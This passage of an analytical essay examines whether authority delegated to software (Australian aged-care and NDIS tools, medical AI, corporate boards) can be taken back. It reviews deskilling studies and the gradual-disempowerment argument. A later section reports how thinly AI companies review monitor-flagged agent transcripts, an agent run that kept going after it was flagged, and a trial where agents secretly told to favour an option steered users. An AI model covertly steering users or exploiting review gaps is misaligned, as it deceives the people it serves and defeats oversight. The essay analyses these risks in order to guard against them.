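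These descriptions are compatible, because a law can grant a much wider power than the government intends to use. Software can safely pay an invoice for a service that is already in someone's plan at an agreed price. The NDIS tests whether support is "reasonable and necessary", and applying that test to a new wheelchair involves weighing a person's independence against cost. A narrower clause could have let software pay invoices for agreed services without letting it decide whether to fund a wheelchair.

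Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and it became law with Royal Assent the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The July amendments included a measure on the transparency of automated decisions, and the government made further changes in August after hearing from people with disabilities, families and advocates, according to the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Santow's criticism therefore applies to an earlier version of the bill, and the Act may address some of it.

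A power like the one in the original bill could not have prevented the home-care failure, because it authorises automation rather than limiting it. Such a power would have failed section 35a's general test, which the home-care tool probably passes. Yet someone could fare better under the NDIS approach if a reviewer had full discretion to reconsider the computer's judgement, because the home-care rules leave the reviewer little to reconsider. The power to change a result therefore matters more to the person affected than whether lawyers classify the original decision as discretionary.

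### What an override should cover

Of the rules considered here, only the Senate's bill and Anderson's recommendation would have dealt with the problem directly, and both need careful wording. Anderson would allow a substitute decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The first ground is fairly narrow, but the second could justify almost any increase, because nearly every frail person would benefit from more help. An assessor who applied the second ground literally would never consider the people still waiting.

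Ruston's bill refers to inaccurate results, which raises the question of what makes a funding level accurate. Suppose the form doesn't record how badly the father's memory fails at night. If an assessor raises his level for that reason, she is correcting the description of his needs, which she is well placed to do. But suppose the form describes him perfectly and she thinks the government gives too little to people with memory problems. If she raises his level, she replaces the balance that ministers set for the whole country with her own, and another man with the same condition but a stricter assessor gets nothing extra.

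A good law would let her act on the first kind of disagreement and require her to report the second. She would record her reason in both cases, and the department would have to publish how often assessors raised and lowered results and for which conditions. If hundreds of assessors reported the same objection about memory loss, ministers would have to change the rule or defend it publicly. Some cases will fit neither description neatly, especially when a rare illness makes the ordinary categories inappropriate, and the exceptional-circumstances route could handle those.

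Such a duty could extend beyond aged care. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. If the framework covers only AI, or only decisions that still involve discretion, it will not cover future points tables that Parliament makes binding.

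## Whether the authority can be taken back

If Australia's Parliament again lets assessors replace the home-care tool's results, those who joined since November 2025 will have no experience of doing so. They will have the legal power but may not recognise a bad result. Once nobody can use such a power, delegation has become abdication, even though no one chose it.

Authority given to a machine can become hard to take back because staff lose the skills they would need, or because competition from rivals who automate makes it too expensive to stop using the machine. Other systems may also come to depend on the machine's results, or people may come to want what it rewards. The evidence is strongest for the loss of skills, but even there it is mixed.

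### Lost skills

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them unprepared when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It adds that newcomers who rely on these agents may never learn the job.

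The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, comparing 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without AI, some before their hospitals introduced it and some after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal that needs more testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

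A Norwegian trial went further by taking the software away again. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
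| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

Randomized experiments can better isolate the effect of AI, but most last minutes rather than years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the larger of their two experiments on fractions, with 585 people in the final sample, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those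 who had worked alone throughout. Most of the loss came from people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. That comparison is weaker because participants chose how to use the assistant, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. A quarter of an hour of help can hardly have made anyone forget fractions. In the smaller experiment, people who lost the assistant also skipped more problems, so part of the effect may be a loss of patience.

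Other trials conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another, people who had an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test and kept most of the gain a week later. The gains came mainly from those who had asked it to explain concepts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent experiments don't by themselves establish durable skill loss. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would later do at logic puzzles without it. An agency therefore can't tell from its staff's current results whether they could manage without AI.

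Aviation has a longer record, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls it the best-established template. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual flying skills but get worse at diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. The skills an official needs to supervise software are closer to the ones that decline. But none of these studies tested whether people get worse at weighing one value against another, so the fear that a daughter or a minister would lose that ability is still conjecture.

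Organisations can also let skills fade for sensible reasons. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for when people work alongside an automated checker. As the checker improves, extra practice prevents fewer errors, so the organisation buys less of it. In the paper's example, the best checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it fails, the organisation that relied on it catches only 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75.0% for one that had the weakest checker. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods because retraining begins at once. These figures illustrate the model and don't describe a real organisation.

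*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) similarly treats skill loss as something a firm controls when it decides which workers to keep involved. If that is right, a firm can avoid the loss, but it has to notice it first. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians said they had become less sharp at manual planning after adopting AI, while faster work and higher patient numbers hid the problem. Switching the system off would not immediately help because, as *AI Debris* (2026) points out, an organisation may by then be short of skilled staff and of knowledge that nobody wrote down.

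### Rivals who automate

Competition may keep a company from taking a decision back from AI even when it has the staff to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that give AI more control. The paper also expects "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop paying for training in a skill because they think AI will soon have it, so the skill becomes scarce before any machine can replace it.

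*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) explains why the pressure to cut human review grows as automation spreads. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human review. Cutting the review would save only a tenth of the time. If software later does the other 90 hours of work in 5, the project takes 15 hours, and cutting the review would make it three times as fast. Some evidence suggests that people have become the slow part at AI companies. Anthropic reports that sessions of its AI model, Claude, spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

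The claim that competition will force companies to remove the person is conjecture. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slower pace, which suggests that they feel the pressure but don't think it irresistible. The argument also applies poorly to many institutions that settle value conflicts. An American lung patient can't switch to a faster national transplant network, and Australia has only one home-care system. The pressure on public bodies comes from budgets rather than competitors. An agency that has cut its assessors because software made them unnecessary would need new money to hire them back, and a finance minister could refuse it.

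### Systems that depend on the result

If the Australian department withdrew its home-care tool, it would still need some way to set each applicant's funding. Support plans depend on that funding, and families and providers make commitments based on the plans. Withdrawing a tool requires more changes when more people and programs use its results.

The evidence for this route is mostly individual cases, and they support different conclusions. Health New Zealand dropped Auckland's surgical scores against an independent panel's advice, while Australia's employment department took months to pause its unlawful payment cancellations. That delay shows that software can keep running after people know it is wrong, but it doesn't prove that other systems depended on the software, since officials can be slow for many reasons.

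### Values that shift

The power to revoke is also useless if nobody wants to use it. Suppose the father's family installs sensors that produce a weekly safety score, but nothing measures whether he enjoyed the week. After three years, his daughter may come to think of a good week as one without alerts, and so see no reason to turn the sensors off.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* describes how something similar could happen to a whole society. It uses "delegation" only for cases where people follow an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought of their own. If many people do this with similar systems, they may make more similar decisions and take on values that developers unknowingly built into those systems. Future models will then learn from the behaviour of people whom earlier models influenced. Developers can keep old data free of machine-written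 text, but they can't recover a population that has never taken a machine's advice.

Researchers have evidence for some of the steps. Words that language models favour have spread into academic writing and podcasts. In experiments, AI help made individual stories and ideas better or more original but also more like one another, and trials have found models at least as persuasive as people. None of this shows that anyone's values have moved towards what a system rewards. *The social consequences of AI delegation* also acknowledges that most surveys measure willingness or self-reported use, so they don't show that delegation in its strong sense is widespread. It adds that AI can expose people to alternatives they would never have considered, which would work in the opposite direction.

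### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues combine these routes into an argument that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any sudden takeover by machines:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation.
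3. If AI replaces that work and cooperation, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, for example when companies use economic power to influence laws.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The second step is the most distinctive. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if they could still vote.

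Kulveit and colleagues support the historical part of their argument with research on how states developed. The rest is a forecast that assumes AI will outcompete people at almost all mental work, which is a much stronger assumption than that software can rank patients. But their argument shows how abdication could happen collectively even if every decision to delegate looked reasonable.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He calls it technologically deterministic, meaning that the technology drives events and people only react. In the scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and nobody organises, strikes or fights back effectively. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, countries that take different paths, and reversals.

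Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They argue that people might notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that might otherwise restrain them. Jedlička's list of social mechanisms also includes lock-in, which would make the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe more likely. He offers his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. His objection is a persuasive reason to doubt that disempowerment is the natural course of events, but not to doubt that it is possible.

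The cases in Auckland and Australia partly support him, since both tools met public opposition. Health New Zealand dropped the Auckland tool, but the campaign against the Australian one had not restored the override by late October 2026.

### Company boards

Corporate directors are a useful test because American law already gives them both the power and the duty to oversee the company. Delaware, for example, requires every director to be a human being. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that directors' oversight will erode despite this duty as software improves. He describes a company that prepares tax returns using software that reads new tax rules and updates itself. At first, the board might have human specialists check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan thinks directors could do their duty by making sure it stays better, perhaps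 just by confirming that someone has updated it.

This is plausible for tax rules with a clear answer. But suppose the software also decides how to treat an unclear rule, where a bold reading saves customers money and a cautious one protects them from penalties. It can't be better than a person at that until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. To know whether the software is still better, directors would also need people who can still do the specialists' work, and Gan and Gan's model suggests the company would have less and less reason to keep them.

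Fagan also cites scholars who would remove people from some decisions because they think human oversight causes more problems than it solves. The American bail studies partly support this position. He cites others who argue that a board must keep some discretion to overrule its AI. In an extreme example of his own, an automated newsletter with its own payment system keeps publishing and collecting money after every record of its owner has disappeared, so nobody has even the formal power to stop it.

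### Handoff at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research to AI agents, including doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic recently merged and "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic also says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured. OpenAI reports that agents do 5.7 workdays of effort for each human workday. Both companies report their own figures and choose their own measures.

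In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and release. They are more cautious in their detailed account, where they call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff because people still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model.

Human review has shrunk much further. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000 of those flagged and roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. Fifty might be enough if the monitors picked the right ones, but Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the human review step. People can also be too slow. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes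 later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic is considering such a requirement but hasn't said which decisions it would cover. The idea resembles Engin and Hand's Non-Delegable Core, but adds a way to check whether people scrutinize what they approve. The company would mix deliberately flawed proposals in with ordinary ones and count how many of the flawed ones the responsible people rejected. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

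Apollo has reason to doubt that a signature is enough. In a recent trial, AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. How worrying that is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Apollo has tested AI monitors made by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could benefit from rules that require more testing, but the companies' own figures support its concern.

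Planting flaws in proposals to test reviewers works best when the flaw is a definite mistake, such as a skipped safety test. A hard choice may have no wrong answer to plant. An institution could instead give two similar groups of reviewers the same case, with the software's recommendation reversed for one group. If both groups usually approve the recommendation they see, the software is making the decision.

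### The case for optimism

In some ways, software makes authority easier to take back. An institution can correct a formula everywhere at once, as the OPTN did for type O patients, but it cannot change the habits of a dispersed staff that way. It can also return to the old formula if the new one fails. A language model is harder to correct than a formula, because its developer may not know which part of its training produced a bad answer.

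Relieving doctors of routine work can also improve the service. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, in which AI support cut the scan-reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Doctors could spend the time they save on difficult cases. But the trial measured reading with AI support, so it doesn't show how well doctors would cope if the software failed.

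An opinion article in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, introduces an Abu Dhabi report called *The Light Workforce Paradox*, which argues that automation leaves fewer people with heavier decisions. Suppose ten caseworkers handle 1,000 requests a week, of which 50 need an exception, or about five per caseworker. If software takes the rest and the agency keeps two caseworkers, each must handle 25 exceptions a week, with no routine requests in between. Caseworkers get more time for exceptions only if the agency cuts their jobs more slowly than their routine work.

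The article also gives the example of a caseworker who gets an accurate recommendation with every request and gradually reads the files less closely. When the software correctly applies the rules and recommends refusing someone who missed a deadline while in hospital, she accepts as usual. She had the authority to make an exception but no longer noticed when a case called for one. The example is invented, but it shows a weakness in the optimistic case, because people may learn to recognise exceptions by handling ordinary files.

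### Keeping the power usable

American nuclear regulators keep reactor operators in practice by requiring them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. A benefits agency could require its officials to decide a set number of cases each quarter before seeing the software's answer. It would also have to keep records of this practice. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that it could not easily determine how often they did. Medical staff could use simulations or old files where practising on real patients might harm them.

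An organisation can't rely on retraining people after a failure. If training takes four months to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each month, Gan and Gan calculate that the organisation must start with about 37% more skill than it will need. In their model, keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the best checker. A cheaper emergency measure is to let reviewers raise more false alarms. If they wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%.

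For a value conflict, the fallback also has to specify who decides, by what rule, and how many cases they can handle in a day. The Australian department could test this by running one region without its algorithm for a week, with clinicians setting funding levels within the same budget. If the clinicians couldn't keep up, the department would learn this before an emergency.

Normally, people who want to take authority back from a system must win a vote or persuade a minister. If the authority has an expiry date, the people who want to keep the system have to make their case instead. The OPTN's emergency change to the lung score, for example, will lapse after a year unless its Board acts. But an agency that can't run the service without the software will renew it even if the evidence is against it. Before each renewal, the agency should therefore try the fallback, test whether its reviewers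 catch planted errors, and publish the results. If the reviewers approve most of the errors, the agency should stop describing their approval as a safeguard until it has fixed the problem.

A family can do a small version of this. If the father agrees and someone can visit every day, his daughter could turn the sensors off for a week once or twice a year. She would learn whether the family can manage without them, and he might tell her that he prefers having them off.
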